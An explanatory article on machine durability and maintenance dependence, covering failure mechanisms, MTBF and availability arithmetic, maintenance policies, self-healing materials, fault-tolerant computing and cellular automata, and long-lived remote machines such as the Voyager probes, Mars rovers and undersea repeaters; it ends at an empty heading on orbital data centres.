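# Durability and maintenance dependence of advanced machines and robots

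## Why do machines break down, and how is reliability measured?

Every part of a machine changes with use and time. Metal cracks, surfaces wear away, and batteries and insulation alter chemically. Eventually one of these changes stops the machine or spoils its output, and someone has to repair it, replace it or do without it. Reliability engineering studies when this happens and what people can do about it. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its methods began with nineteenth-century insurance companies, which had to work out profitable rates for insuring ships and lives. Engineers now use the same methods to estimate how durable a robot or computer is and how much maintenance it needs to stay in service.

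*Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) for Command, Control, Communications, Computer, Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (US Department of the Army, 2003) defines reliability as the probability that an item will do its job without failure for a specified time under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a pump that runs for years on clean water may last only weeks on seawater. The definition of failure is also partly a choice. NASA's maintenance guide for its buildings and equipment (2008) counts loss of acceptable quality as failure, as well as outright stoppage. By that standard, a robot arm has failed if it still moves but puts each component a millimetre off its mark.

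### How machines degrade

Repeated loads can break a part even when each is far smaller than the load that would break it at once. This is called fatigue. Each cycle slightly lengthens a small crack, until the remaining metal can no longer carry the load. Engineers often estimate the damage with Miner's rule, under which n cycles at a stress that would break the part after N cycles use up a fraction n/N of its life. Temperature swings have a similar effect, because joined materials expand by different amounts. Solder joints in electronic equipment crack this way as the equipment heats and cools. In the model NIST gives for such cracks, the number of cycles to failure is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the temperature range, so halving the range gives about four times as many cycles.

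Wear is the loss of material from surfaces that rub together or are exposed to moving grit and fluid. In the gears of a robot's joint, fine metal particles get into the grease, scratch the teeth and release more particles. The gap between the teeth grows and the arm loses precision. Calendar age is a poor guide to wear. The *MTBF sucks workbook* (2025) gives the example of ball bearings, whose age engineers count in revolutions, so a two-year-old bearing that has hardly turned may be effectively younger than a week-old one that has been used heavily. Lubrication and alignment also matter a great deal.

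Corrosion is a chemical reaction between a metal and its surroundings, such as when water and oxygen turn a steel bolt into rust. It also attacks electronics, where moisture helps metal ions move across a circuit board and eventually bridge two conductors.

Batteries also age chemically. In a lithium-ion cell, side reactions build a film on the negative electrode, which traps lithium that would otherwise carry charge. Charging and discharging also make the electrode materials swell and shrink, which cracks them. Both processes reduce capacity, so a warehouse robot with an old battery runs for less time between charges. The battery loses some capacity even when the robot is idle.

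Computer chips also wear out, even though they have no moving parts. In electromigration, a dense current gradually pushes metal atoms along a chip's microscopic wiring until a gap opens and the circuit breaks. Higher heat and current both speed up this process. In the standard model, lifetime is inversely proportional to about the square of the current density, so doubling the density cuts lifetime to roughly a quarter.

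Radiation from outside a machine damages its materials. Fast particles knock atoms out of place in a crystal and leave trapped charge in insulating layers, which is why a satellite's solar panels lose output over the years. A single particle can also flip a stored bit without doing lasting harm. These cosmic-ray hits arrive at a constant average rate, so a new chip is as exposed to them as an old one of the same design.

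Temperature strongly affects the chemical mechanisms and those in which atoms drift through a material. The Arrhenius equation makes time to failure proportional to e^(ΔH/kT), where T is absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and ΔH is the activation energy, the barrier that atoms must cross for the damage to proceed. NIST calculates that a part at 25°C lasts 133 times as long as the same part at 125°C if the activation energy is 0.5 electronvolts, and about 17,600 times as long if it is 1.0 electronvolts. Cooling can therefore greatly extend a part's life, but how much depends on the mechanism, and it does little to slow the wear of a gear.

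### Failure rate and the bathtub curve

The failure rate is the chance, per hour of operation, that a part or machine that is still working will fail. If 1,000 pumps start a 720-hour month and ten of them fail during it, the failure rate for that month is 10 divided by 720,000 pump-hours, or about 14 per million hours. In symbols, the failure rate at time t is h(t) = f(t)/(1 − F(t)), where F(t) is the share of the original population that has failed by time t and f(t) is the speed at which that share grows.

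The failure rate of many products follows a bathtub-shaped curve as they age. It starts high, because some units left the factory with defects, and falls over several weeks or a few months. It then stays flat for a long time, with failures occurring more or less at random, before climbing as materials wear out. Human death rates follow a similar curve. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts the chance of dying within the year in the United States in 2024 at 5.5 per 1,000 for newborns, 0.1 per 1,000 at age ten and 3.9 per 1,000 at fifty. The length of the flat period varies among machines, and robots contain both electrical and mechanical parts. According to *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE), the flat period is much longer for electrical devices than for mechanical ones.

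Not all equipment follows the bathtub curve. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a study by two United Airlines engineers for the US Department of Defense, identified six failure patterns, of which this is one. The shares below come from Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy*.

| Pattern | How the failure rate changes with age | Share |
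|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | High, then flat, then rising | 4% |
| Wear-out | Flat, then rising steeply | 2% |
| Fatigue | Rising gradually throughout | 5% |
| Initial break-in | Low at first, then rising quickly to a plateau | 7% |
| Random | Constant | 14% |
| Infant mortality | High at first, then falling to a plateau | 68% |

Only the top three rows, 11% in all, show parts becoming steadily more likely to fail in old age. Zabawski (2018), in *Failure probability curves*, points out that the bathtub curve is an aggregate of other curves, which helps explain why it can describe a population of whole machines fairly well even though few of their parts follow it. The percentages come from airline experience in the 1960s and 1970s, and they probably understate age-related failure in robots, whose gears, cables and bearings rub and flex all day.

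Most reliability calculations rely on two formulas. The first, the exponential model, applies to the flat stretch, where the failure rate is a constant λ. The chance that a part survives to time t is R(t) = e^(−λt), and the average time to failure is 1/λ. Under this model parts do not age, so a part that has run for ten years is as likely to survive the next hour as it was on its first day. Only about 37% of parts last as long as the average, because e^(−1) ≈ 0.37.

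The second formula, the Weibull model, allows for ageing. JMP's *Weibull Analysis* writes the share of parts that have failed by time t as F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/α)^β), where α is the characteristic life, the age by which 63% have failed, and β is the shape parameter. The failure rate falls over time if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. When β equals 1, the formula reduces to the exponential. NIST gives the example of car fuel pumps with a β of 1.5 and a characteristic life of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of the pumps fail in the first five years, and about 48% of the survivors fail in the next five. Under an exponential model, the two percentages would be equal.

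### Why MTBF is not a lifespan

Manufacturers often summarize reliability as the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is the total operating hours of a fleet divided by its number of failures. Suppose a company runs 1,000 new machines for 500 hours each and one of them fails. The MTBF is 500,000 hours, or 57 years, although no machine in the test has run for more than three weeks. This figure correctly reflects the average failure rate of machines of that age, but it doesn't show when they will start to wear out.

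Engineers like to use human mortality to show that mean time between failures (MTBF) can far exceed actual lifespan. Reliability Academy's *MTBF* calculates an MTBF of 800 years for a population of 500,000 in which 625 people die in a year. Real figures for young adults are close to this. In Arias and colleagues' tables, an American aged 30 had a 1 in 788 chance of dying within the year, which corresponds to an MTBF of about 790 years. At 27 the chance was 1 in 973, for an MTBF of nearly a thousand years. Yet the average 30-year-old could expect to live only another 50.3 years, because death rates rise with age.

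Hard drives show the same gap between MTBF and actual lifespan. *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?*, by the cloud storage company Backblaze, puts the recent failure rate of its fleet of about 317,000 drives at 1.36% a year. That rate corresponds to an MTBF of about 74 years, yet the fleet's failure rate stays fairly even for most of a drive's life and then climbs to a peak of 4.25% a year at ten years and three months.

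Measuring a machine's actual lifespan requires observing failures, which are rare in good machines. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of units tested. According to NIST, a test in which five out of ten units fail is more informative than one in which two out of a thousand do. A company that has sold a new robot model for a year cannot have observed how it behaves in its tenth year. The company can run some units hotter, faster or damper than normal to make them fail sooner, then convert the results to ordinary conditions. But each failure mechanism has its own conversion factor, so a test that ages the wiring by ten years may age the bearings by one.

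### A robot with forty joints

Suppose a robot has 40 joints, each with an MTBF of 20,000 hours. That is more than two years of continuous running, and for a single joint it sounds respectable. Suppose also that the robot needs every joint, that the joints fail independently and that their failure rates are constant. Engineers call this a series system, and in a series system the failure rates add up:

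- each joint fails at a rate of 1/20,000 = 0.00005 per hour
- 40 joints fail at a combined rate of 40 × 0.00005 = 0.002 per hour
- the robot's MTBF is 1/0.002 = 500 hours

So the robot breaks down about once every three weeks of continuous work. Its chance of running for a week without a failure is e^(−168/500), or 71%. For the whole robot to have an MTBF of 20,000 hours, as each joint does now, each joint would need an MTBF of 800,000 hours. This count leaves out the battery, cameras, computer and wiring, which would add more failures.

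Whether a breakdown every 500 hours is tolerable depends on how long each one lasts. Availability, the share of time a machine is fit to work, takes account of both:

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time)

If a robot runs for an average of 500 hours between failures and a technician with a spare joint can repair it in 8 hours, its availability is 500/508, or about 98%. If the robot stands idle for 72 hours waiting for the part, availability falls to 500/572, or about 87%, and to 86% if the 8-hour repair comes on top of the wait. Over a year of round-the-clock operation, the robot would lose about six days in the first case and about fifty in the last.

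The robot is equally sturdy in both cases, and only the supply of parts changed. If stoppages still lasted 80 hours, recovering the lost availability would require an MTBF of 5,000 hours, which means joints that last ten times as long. Keeping a spare on the shelf has the same effect and is much easier.

The Department of the Army distinguishes inherent availability, which counts only repair time as downtime, from operational availability, which also counts delays and planned servicing. A manufacturer can quote inherent availability from its own data, but operational availability depends on where the machine is and who looks after it.

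### Ways of maintaining a machine

The simplest policy, repair on failure, is to run the machine until something breaks and then fix it. This is often the sensible choice for a cheap part whose failure harms nobody, and the Department of the Army notes that it can cost less than prevention even where prevention would work.

Scheduled maintenance replaces or overhauls parts at fixed intervals, whatever their condition. Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022) cites a US Government Accountability Office example in which mechanics change a tyre every 30,000 miles or three years. The policy is based on the belief that parts become more likely to fail as they age, which was wrong for most of the aircraft parts in the table above. Replacing a part whose failure rate doesn't change with age does not make failure less likely, and replacing one with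 high infant mortality makes failure more likely, at least for a while. The mechanic may also damage something while fitting the new part. Airlines responded by scheduling fewer overhauls. The DC-8 airliner had 339 items due for regular overhaul under the older approach, while the later DC-10 had seven.

Fixed replacement intervals can also work poorly for parts that do wear out. NASA reproduces a test in which thirty identical ball bearings ran until they failed. Their lives varied so widely that any single replacement date would have discarded many good bearings or let many fail in service. NASA still recommends fixed intervals where abrasion, corrosion or fatigue makes failure depend closely on age or use.

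Condition-based maintenance schedules work according to a machine's measured condition rather than at fixed intervals. Technicians or sensors track something that changes before a part fails, such as vibration, temperature or the length of a crack, and work is scheduled when the reading crosses a limit. Engineers call it predictive maintenance when the trend is also used to forecast the failure. In NASA's example, a fan vibrating at 0.2 inches per second is nearer to failure than an identical fan at 0.1 and needs more frequent checks. Once a reading passes the alert limit, a quarterly check should become one every three or four weeks. The method works only for failures that give enough warning to act on, as bearings often do by growing noisy, and not for sudden faults such as those caused by cosmic rays.

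At best, these maintenance policies preserve the reliability that designers built into a machine. The Department of the Army lists spares, procedures, labour, training, transport, facilities and test equipment among the things maintenance requires. A machine that could maintain itself would still have to get all of these.

### Designing for failure

Since parts will fail, designers also try to limit the effects of failures. One way is redundancy, which means having more parts or units than the task needs, so that some can fail without stopping it. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine. Extra parts also need extra maintenance. A machine with two pumps where one would do will stop less often, but if both pumps run all the time, its owner will have about twice as many pump failures to repair.

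A fail-safe machine is designed so that a fault brings it to a harmless state, usually a stop. Many industrial robot arms have brakes that a spring clamps shut unless an electric current holds them open, so a power cut locks the arm in place instead of letting it fall.

A fail-operational machine keeps working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous or costly. An airliner's flight controls must be fail-operational, since the aircraft cannot safely stop in the air.

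## Can any machine be made indestructible?

No physical object is indestructible. Information and populations of copies can last far longer than any object, but only while something supplies them with energy and working parts. When a robot arm breaks, for example, its owner can load the program that ran it into a new arm. A fleet in which new robots replace broken ones can outlast every robot in it.

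### What limits a physical object

A solid holds together because its atoms bond to one another, and every bond breaks if it receives enough energy. Breaking a single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts, roughly 140 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, so a diamond does not fall apart at that temperature. But large objects are much weaker than their bonds would allow because they contain scratches, pores and misplaced atoms. A load concentrates at the tip of a flaw, where it can break the bonds a few at a time.

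Heat sets another limit. Tungsten melts at 3,422°C, higher than any other metal, and the most heat-resistant compounds melt at around 4,000°C, but a plasma cutting torch runs at well over 10,000°C. A working machine fails long before its shell melts, because manufacturers typically rate ordinary computer chips for no more than 70 to 125°C. A designer can't just seal the chips inside thick insulation, because they produce heat that has to escape.

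Even an object that nobody touches changes over time. The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, does not decrease. Repair can restore order in a machine because the machine is not isolated. It takes in energy and fresh material, and gives off heat and waste. A refrigerator similarly keeps food cold by warming the kitchen. A machine could repair itself indefinitely only if it always had a source of energy and somewhere to put its waste heat.

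### Robots that survive crushing and falls

Engineers can still make robots much harder to break, often by making them soft or small. *A Resilient, Untethered Soft Robot* (Tolley et al., 2014) describes a 65-centimetre silicone robot that survived snow, puddles, brief contact with flames and being run over by a car. *Insect-scale fast moving and ultrarobust soft robot* (Wu et al., 2019) describes a tiny robot, made from a thin curved film, that kept moving after bearing an adult's footstep, a load about a million times its own weight.

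Small size helps a robot survive falls as well. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a robot, it weighs eight times as much, but the cross-section of its legs is only four times as large. In a fall from the same height, each square centimetre of leg must absorb twice the energy. Larger robots need another way to spread the shock. NASA has experimented with tensegrity robots, in which a net of cables holds rigid rods apart, so the whole structure flexes on landing instead of one leg snapping.

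Each of these robots resists only particular kinds of damage. Scissors would destroy the film robot, and surviving one footstep is no evidence that it could survive years of fatigue.

### Materials that heal

Some materials can close their own cracks. In *Autonomic Healing of Polymer Composites* (2001), White and colleagues described a plastic containing microscopic capsules of liquid. A crack tore the capsules open, and the liquid ran into the gap and hardened on contact with grains of catalyst. The plastic regained up to 75% of its toughness. But each capsule works only once, so a second crack in the same place gets little or no filling.

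A newer method repairs cracks by melting the same glue again and again. Turicek, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Self-healing for the long haul*, tested it on a layered composite of glass fibres and epoxy, a general type of material common in aircraft and wind turbines. One of the worst failures in these composites is delamination, in which the layers separate. The team printed a meltable plastic between the layers and embedded electric heaters. An automated rig pulled the layers apart to make a 50-millimetre crack, closed it, and ran the heaters at about 12 watts for 15 minutes. The plastic melted, flowed into the crack and set as it cooled. The rig did this 1,000 times in about 40 days.

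The healed material's resistance to delamination fell from 175% of an ordinary composite's to 60% by the end of testing. Fragments of broken fibre built up in the plastic, and the reactions that bond it to the epoxy declined. Turicek and colleagues estimate that healing the material every three months would keep it at least as resistant as a new ordinary composite for 125 years. That would take about 500 heals, well within the number they tested.

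The number of years is much less certain, because a 40-day laboratory test cannot reproduce a century of sunlight, moisture and heater ageing. The team has also extrapolated wrongly before. In an earlier study, recovery seemed to have levelled off at about 80% of the original resistance after 100 cycles, but the longer test showed that it had not. The method doesn't rejoin snapped fibres, and each repair needs a working heater circuit and, even for a laboratory sample, about 3 watt-hours of energy.

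Metals can heal too, at least on a tiny scale. Fatigue causes up to 90% of the failures of structural parts in service (Barr, Duong et al., *Autonomous healing of fatigue cracks via cold welding*, 2023), so a metal that closed its own fatigue cracks would be very useful. The researchers repeatedly stretched a platinum foil 40 nanometres thick inside an electron microscope. About 40 minutes into one experiment, one end of a crack fused along 18 nanometres (StatNano, 2023). Local forces had pushed the crack's clean faces together, and the faces bonded without heat, a process called cold welding. As the stretching continued, the metal cracked again along a different path.

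The vacuum inside the microscope probably helped the metal heal. Reinhard Pippan, a retired physicist quoted by Gasparini in *Self-Healing Metal Observed*, suggests that air would oxidize the faces of a crack and stop them from bonding, although a crack sealed inside the metal might still heal. Brad Boyce, one of the experimenters, said in *'Stunning' discovery* (2023) that the team did not know whether ordinary metals could heal this way in air.

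Neither the composite nor the platinum can replace lost material. What wears off a gear tooth ends up as dust in the grease, and heating or pressing can't put it back.

### Reliable computing with unreliable parts

Information is easier to preserve than an object, because an exact copy is as good as the original. It still decays if nothing corrects it. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, considered a memory unit that stores one bit by copying it afresh at every step. If each copying goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that the bit is still right after s steps is

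P(s) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2ε)^s

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the bit has a 57% chance of being right after 1,000 steps and almost exactly 50% after 5,000.

Voting can stop this decay. Suppose three machines compute the same bit, each with a probability η of being wrong, and a voting component passes on the majority's answer. The voter is unreliable too, and errs with probability ε. If all the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong output is

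η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Here 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three machines are wrong. Suppose the voter errs 1% of the time and each machine is wrong 20% of the time. One vote lowers the error rate to 11%. If three such outputs feed another vote, and the process repeats, the rate falls to 4.4%, then 1.6%, then 1.1%. Further rounds of voting hold it just above the voter's own error rate.

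The method works only if ε is below 1/6. Above that threshold, repeated voting brings the error rate to 50%, however good the starting copies were. Even below it, if the machines are wrong more than half the time at the start, repeated voting raises the error rate towards 99% and keeps it there.

The threshold of 1/6 applies to the ideal case. Von Neumann's method for making any circuit reliable by tripling its parts required an error rate below 0.73%, and the number of parts roughly tripled with every step of the computation. He estimated that at 160 steps, the machine would need more parts than there are electrons in the universe.

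A second design, called multiplexing, grew much more slowly. It carried each bit on a bundle of wires, which counted as 1 if at least 93% of them were live and as 0 if at most 7% were. After each operation, extra components shuffled the wires and pushed the bundle back towards one extreme or the other. The threshold was about 1.07%. In von Neumann's example, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each erring once in 200 operations, would need about 14,000 copies of everything to average eight hours between errors. A quarter more copies would make it 1,600 times as reliable.

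These calculations treat ε as constant and errors as independent. Von Neumann called the constant error rate "an unrealistic assumption", since a part's chance of failure can vary with its inputs, its history and its surroundings. With wear, a machine that easily met a threshold when new may no longer meet it.

### Memory that repairs itself

Cellular automata are a stricter test of whether a memory can maintain itself than von Neumann's designs, in which a wire can run from one end of the machine to the other. A cellular automaton is a grid of identical cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state by a fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. In a noisy cellular automaton, every update has a small chance of going wrong.

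Suppose a line of cells stores a 0 by having every cell hold 0. Sooner or later, noise produces an island of 1s. Having each cell adopt the majority state of itself and its two neighbours barely affects a large island, because only the cells at its ends have a neighbour in a different state. Noise moves those ends at random. More islands appear while the old one remains, and eventually the line loses the stored bit.

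Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, describes a rule for a flat grid in which each cell adopts the majority state of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Because the vote includes only these two neighbours, every island of wrong cells shrinks from the north-east at a steady speed. Weak enough noise slows the shrinking but cannot stop it, even when all the errors turn cells to 1. Simulations suggest that the rule can cope with errors in 6% of updates.

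At least one rule tolerates more noise than Toom's. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) describes a machine-learning search for new rules, in which 37 of 1,000 training runs produced robust memories. On the paper's noise scale, one rule tolerates about 26%, compared with 14% for Toom's.

A single line of cells is much harder to protect, and for years many mathematicians conjectured that every noisy one must lose its memory. Péter Gács disproved the conjecture in 1986 and later extended the result to cells that do not update in step. His *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* describes a version in which a block of cells acts as one larger and more reliable cell, a block of those acts as a still more reliable one, and so on without end. The hierarchy exists only as a pattern in the cells' states, so noise keeps damaging it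 and the cells have to keep rebuilding it. Gács points out that running two computers and comparing them occasionally would not be enough, since both would probably pick up errors between comparisons.

Such a memory lasts forever only on an infinite grid, because on a finite one enough errors will eventually happen together to wipe it out. But in Toom's and Gács's models, the memory's expected life grows at least exponentially with the size of the grid, so a fairly small increase in grid size can extend it greatly.

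It is also hard to keep every part of a large machine in step, and a rule that works when all the cells update together may fail when they don't. Some of the two-dimensional memories introduced in *Squeezing codes* (2025) failed this way in computer tests. Chakraborty and Lee (2026), in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*, have since proved that one of those memories and new ones in two and three dimensions withstand weak noise even when each cell updates at random times.

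All this correction takes energy. Correcting an error means erasing the wrong value, and the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. In theory a computer can avoid releasing this heat by working reversibly, so that each step could run backwards. But Taati (2021), in *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything*, proved that noise destroys the information in such an automaton exponentially fast, because the automaton cannot get rid of the disorder that noise brings in. A memory would therefore always need some power, though it could be very little. A solid block of self-correcting cells also could not grow without limit, because each cell gives off heat and, as Gács notes, would need its own escape route for it.

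In *What Are the Assumptions of Classical Fault-Tolerance?*, the physicist Dave Bacon suggests that reliable classical computing needs the same things as reliable quantum computing: somewhere to dump entropy, many operations running in parallel, and noise that is "not too ridiculous".

It also needs working parts. Most of these proofs assume transient faults, which change what a cell holds but leave the cell intact. Gács (1986) concentrated on such faults, partly because he expected the same methods to apply later to permanent ones, and *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates* (2008) also considered a model that includes manufacturing faults. Spare cells can make up for some dead ones. But if cells wear out and nothing replaces them, dead cells will eventually outnumber working ones, and no rule can preserve the memory.

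### How long could digital information last?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years and perhaps trillions. Their argument is partly that AGI would make it possible to store complex values as digital data. Error correction would keep the data accurate, and storing copies in many places would let it survive disasters that destroyed some of them. In their view, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent agent could then interrupt the institution.

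Some arithmetic with hard drives shows how powerful this idea is and how much it depends on maintenance. Suppose three drives hold the same data, each fails at the 1.36% a year that Backblaze reports for its fleet, and the failures are independent. At the end of each week a technician replaces any dead drive and copies the data onto the new one. The data disappear only if all three drives fail in the same week:

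- each drive has a 0.0136/52 = 0.00026 chance of failing in a given week
- all three have a 0.00026³ = 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of failing in the same week
- the archive loses its data about once in a billion years

Without the technician, all three drives have a 41% chance of failing within a century, even if they never wear out. If the technician keeps replacing failed drives, the archive would use about 41 million of them over its billion years.

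The archive therefore lasts because new drives replace the ones that fail. Likewise, a fleet of 1,000 robots that loses a tenth of them each year can go on indefinitely if its owner buys replacements. If the replacements stop, about 350 robots remain after ten years, and the last one breaks down after several decades. For the fleet to last without people, machines would also have to supply the parts and run the factories that make them.

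The billion-year figure also depends on the drives failing independently. If a fire has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of destroying all three, the archive's expected life falls to about 10,000 years, and a fourth drive in the same building would not help. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several redundant parts together. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest spreading the copies out, which works well against fires and earthquakes but less well against a flaw that every copy shares, such as a faulty software update that reaches all the sites at once.

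The argument is strong for the data but weaker for the institution that is supposed to act on it. Random noise need not erase a well-kept archive on any timescale that matters to people, provided that power, spare parts and repair continue and no single event affects every copy. But error correction preserves whatever is in the file, including changes made by someone with access who rewrites every copy.

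If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file, protecting them from random damage would be fairly simple. But the file would have no effect until the system read and applied it, and the system's behaviour could change even if the file stayed the same, because the system may learn new things or meet situations that the file doesn't cover. If the goals were instead mixed up with everything else the system had learned, restoring an old backup would bring back the old goals but erase whatever the system had learned since.

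## How long do machines last where nobody can repair them?

A few machines work where no technician can reach them, or where a visit would cost too much to be routine. Some have run for decades without a new part, though usually with people looking after them remotely.

| Machine | Planned life | Actual life | What ended or limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 and 2 space probes | 5 years | 49 years so far | Falling power, clogged thrusters, old electronics |
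| Opportunity, Mars rover | 90 Martian days | Over 14 years | A dust storm that blocked its sunlight |
| Curiosity, Mars rover | About 2 years | 14 years so far | Damaged wheels, falling power |
| Ingenuity, Mars helicopter | 30 days, up to 5 flights | Almost 3 years, 72 flights | Rotor blades broken in a bad landing |
| Seabed cable repeaters | 25 years | Often 20 years or more | Usually the arrival of better cables |
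| Project Natick, undersea data centre | Up to 5 years | 2 years | Microsoft raised it for study |
| Defiant, uncrewed ship | Up to 1 year at sea | In trials since 2025 | Still under test |

### The Voyager probes

NASA launched the Voyagers in 1977 to study Jupiter and Saturn, and built them to last five years, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 and 2*. Voyager 1 is now about 26 billion kilometres away. A radio command takes 24 hours to reach it, and the reply takes another 24.

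Both Voyager probes run on generators with no moving parts, which convert heat from decaying plutonium into electricity. Chang reports in *Inside NASA's 'big bang'* that each probe had about 470 watts at launch and that Voyager 2 is down to 216. The decay of the fuel accounts for only part of the loss. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of 87.7 years, so after 49 years it still gives off 68% of its original heat, enough for about 319 watts at the generators' original efficiency. Most of the remaining loss comes from the converters, which work less well as they age and as the plutonium cools.

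Each Voyager probe now loses about 4 watts of power a year, so engineers have been switching off equipment. Only three of Voyager 2's ten instruments and two of Voyager 1's still collect data. The engineers have also used up a safety margin by giving Voyager 2's instruments power reserved for a voltage-protection circuit, according to *NASA’s Voyager Will Do More Science With New Power Strategy*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the mission.

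In 2026 Voyager's engineers found another way to save power, which they nicknamed the Big Bang. Voyager 1's tape recorder broke decades ago, but the team had left it on because its waste heat kept nearby fuel lines from freezing. Replacing it with a heater would have used less power but also provided less heat, so that swap alone might have frozen a thruster. The engineers worked out that they could swap three devices at once and keep the whole probe warm enough. They tried this on Voyager 2 for 40 minutes in May and six hours in June, then made it permanent in July, saving about 10 watts. Voyager 1 followed in September, and without the change it would have lost another instrument as early as summer 2027, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). Chang reports that the team hopes to keep Voyager 1 going until 2030 and Voyager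 2 well into 2031.

Clogged thrusters may end the Voyager mission before a lack of power does. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) quotes Joe Westlake, who heads the NASA division responsible for Voyager, as saying that power was "probably one of our last concerns". He was more worried about a rubber diaphragm that is breaking up inside a fuel tank. Its residue clogs the thrusters that keep the antenna pointed at Earth, and if they fail, contact with the probe is lost. By 2024 one set of fuel tubes had narrowed from 0.25 to 0.035 millimetres across, leaving about 2% of the original area.

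The engineers have managed the clogging by switching between three sets of thrusters, in 2002, 2018 and 2024. The last switch was the hardest because the idle thrusters had grown so cold that firing them could have ruined them, and the probe had no spare power to warm them. NASA JPL's *Voyager 1 Team Accomplishes Tricky Thruster Swap* (2024) explains that the team freed enough electricity by turning off one of the main heaters for up to an hour.

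In 2025, NASA engineers recovered a set of thrusters that control Voyager 1's roll, which NASA had considered unusable since 2004. One engineer suspected that the thrusters' heaters had never broken and that a disturbance had flipped a switch in their power circuit. The team sent a command to flip it back, and the heaters warmed up. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) notes that the attempt could have set off a small explosion if the thrusters had fired while cold.

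Voyager 1 can handle some faults without help. In October 2026 its signal disappeared for two days and came back before anyone on Earth had sent a command. One group of thrusters had gone offline, and the probe's software had turned on their backups, as programmed. Engineers have to deal with other faults. When a failed memory chip stopped the probe from sending usable data in November 2023, they took until June 2024 to restore normal operations. On 14 November 2026 they found that the data had stopped again, although the probe's radio signal was still strong. The fault remained on 27 November, according to *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026).

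The Voyagers still depend on maintenance, almost all of it done from Earth. This costs NASA $5–7 million a year, according to Foust. It also relies on a single 70-metre dish in Australia, the only antenna powerful enough to send the probes commands. NASA took that dish offline for most of the period from May 2025 to February 2026 to upgrade it.

### Rovers and a helicopter on Mars

The rover Opportunity landed in January 2004 for a mission of 90 Martian days and worked until June 2018. Its designers had expected dust to settle on the solar panels and gradually reduce their power, but wind kept blowing the panels clean. Then a planet-wide dust storm darkened the sky for weeks, and controllers never regained contact. Its parts had been failing for years. One front wheel lost its steering in 2005, and the rover's long-term memory later stopped working, so it had to send each day's data to Earth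 before shutting down for the night.

Curiosity, which landed on Mars in 2012, runs on a plutonium generator, so it doesn't depend on sunlight. Within about a year, sharp rocks were tearing holes in its thin aluminium wheels. NASA's engineers chose gentler routes and later sent software that adjusts each wheel's speed to the ground beneath it, which reduces the force on the metal. In December 2016 the motor that pushed the drill into rock became unreliable. The engineers spent more than a year developing a way to push the drill with the rover's arm, and Curiosity was drilling again in 2018.

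Ingenuity was a 1.8-kilogram helicopter that NASA sent to show that flight was possible in Mars's thin air. NASA planned up to five flights in 30 days, but the helicopter made 72 between April 2021 and January 2024, with an ordinary mobile-phone processor handling its navigation. It was lost because it flew over terrain its navigation system could not handle, not because it wore out. The system used a camera to track features on the ground, and the last flight crossed smooth sand ripples with hardly any features to track. NASA's investigators concluded that the helicopter probably hit the ground while moving sideways too fast, and that the shock broke the blades.

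### Sealed electronics under the sea

Undersea cables carry data as pulses of light, which fade with distance. Every 60 to 100 kilometres, a repeater in a sealed housing on the seabed amplifies the light, using electricity sent along the cable from shore. A ship can haul up a broken repeater, but this is slow and very expensive, so buyers usually ask for a design life of 25 years. Manufacturers meet it by testing components harshly before assembly and by fitting spare lasers. It also helps that repeaters have no moving parts and that the deep seabed stays a few degrees above freezing. Anchors and fishing gear, rather than failed repeaters, cause most cable faults.

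The first transatlantic telephone cable, TAT-1, went into service in 1956 and worked for 22 years, even though its repeaters were full of vacuum tubes, which regularly burned out in household radios. Operators often retire cables because new ones carry so much more traffic that the old ones no longer pay for themselves.

In Project Natick, Microsoft sealed 12 racks of servers in a steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen and sank it off Orkney, Scotland, in 2018. The cylinder was designed to run for up to five years without maintenance. Microsoft raised it after two years and reported that six of 855 servers (0.7%) had failed, compared with eight of 135 (5.9%) in a parallel test on land.

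The comparison includes only 14 failures, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A standard calculation puts it between about 3-fold and 24-fold, which still clearly favours the sealed servers. The test can't show why they did better. Microsoft's team suspected the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than ordinary air, and the absence of people bumping into equipment. The sea also kept the temperature steady. Anyone seeking the same benefit on land would need to know which of these mattered.

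A single leak could destroy every server in a sealed container. Testing one cylinder for two years provides very little evidence about how likely such a common-cause failure is. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it was no longer running undersea data centres.

### Data centres in orbit

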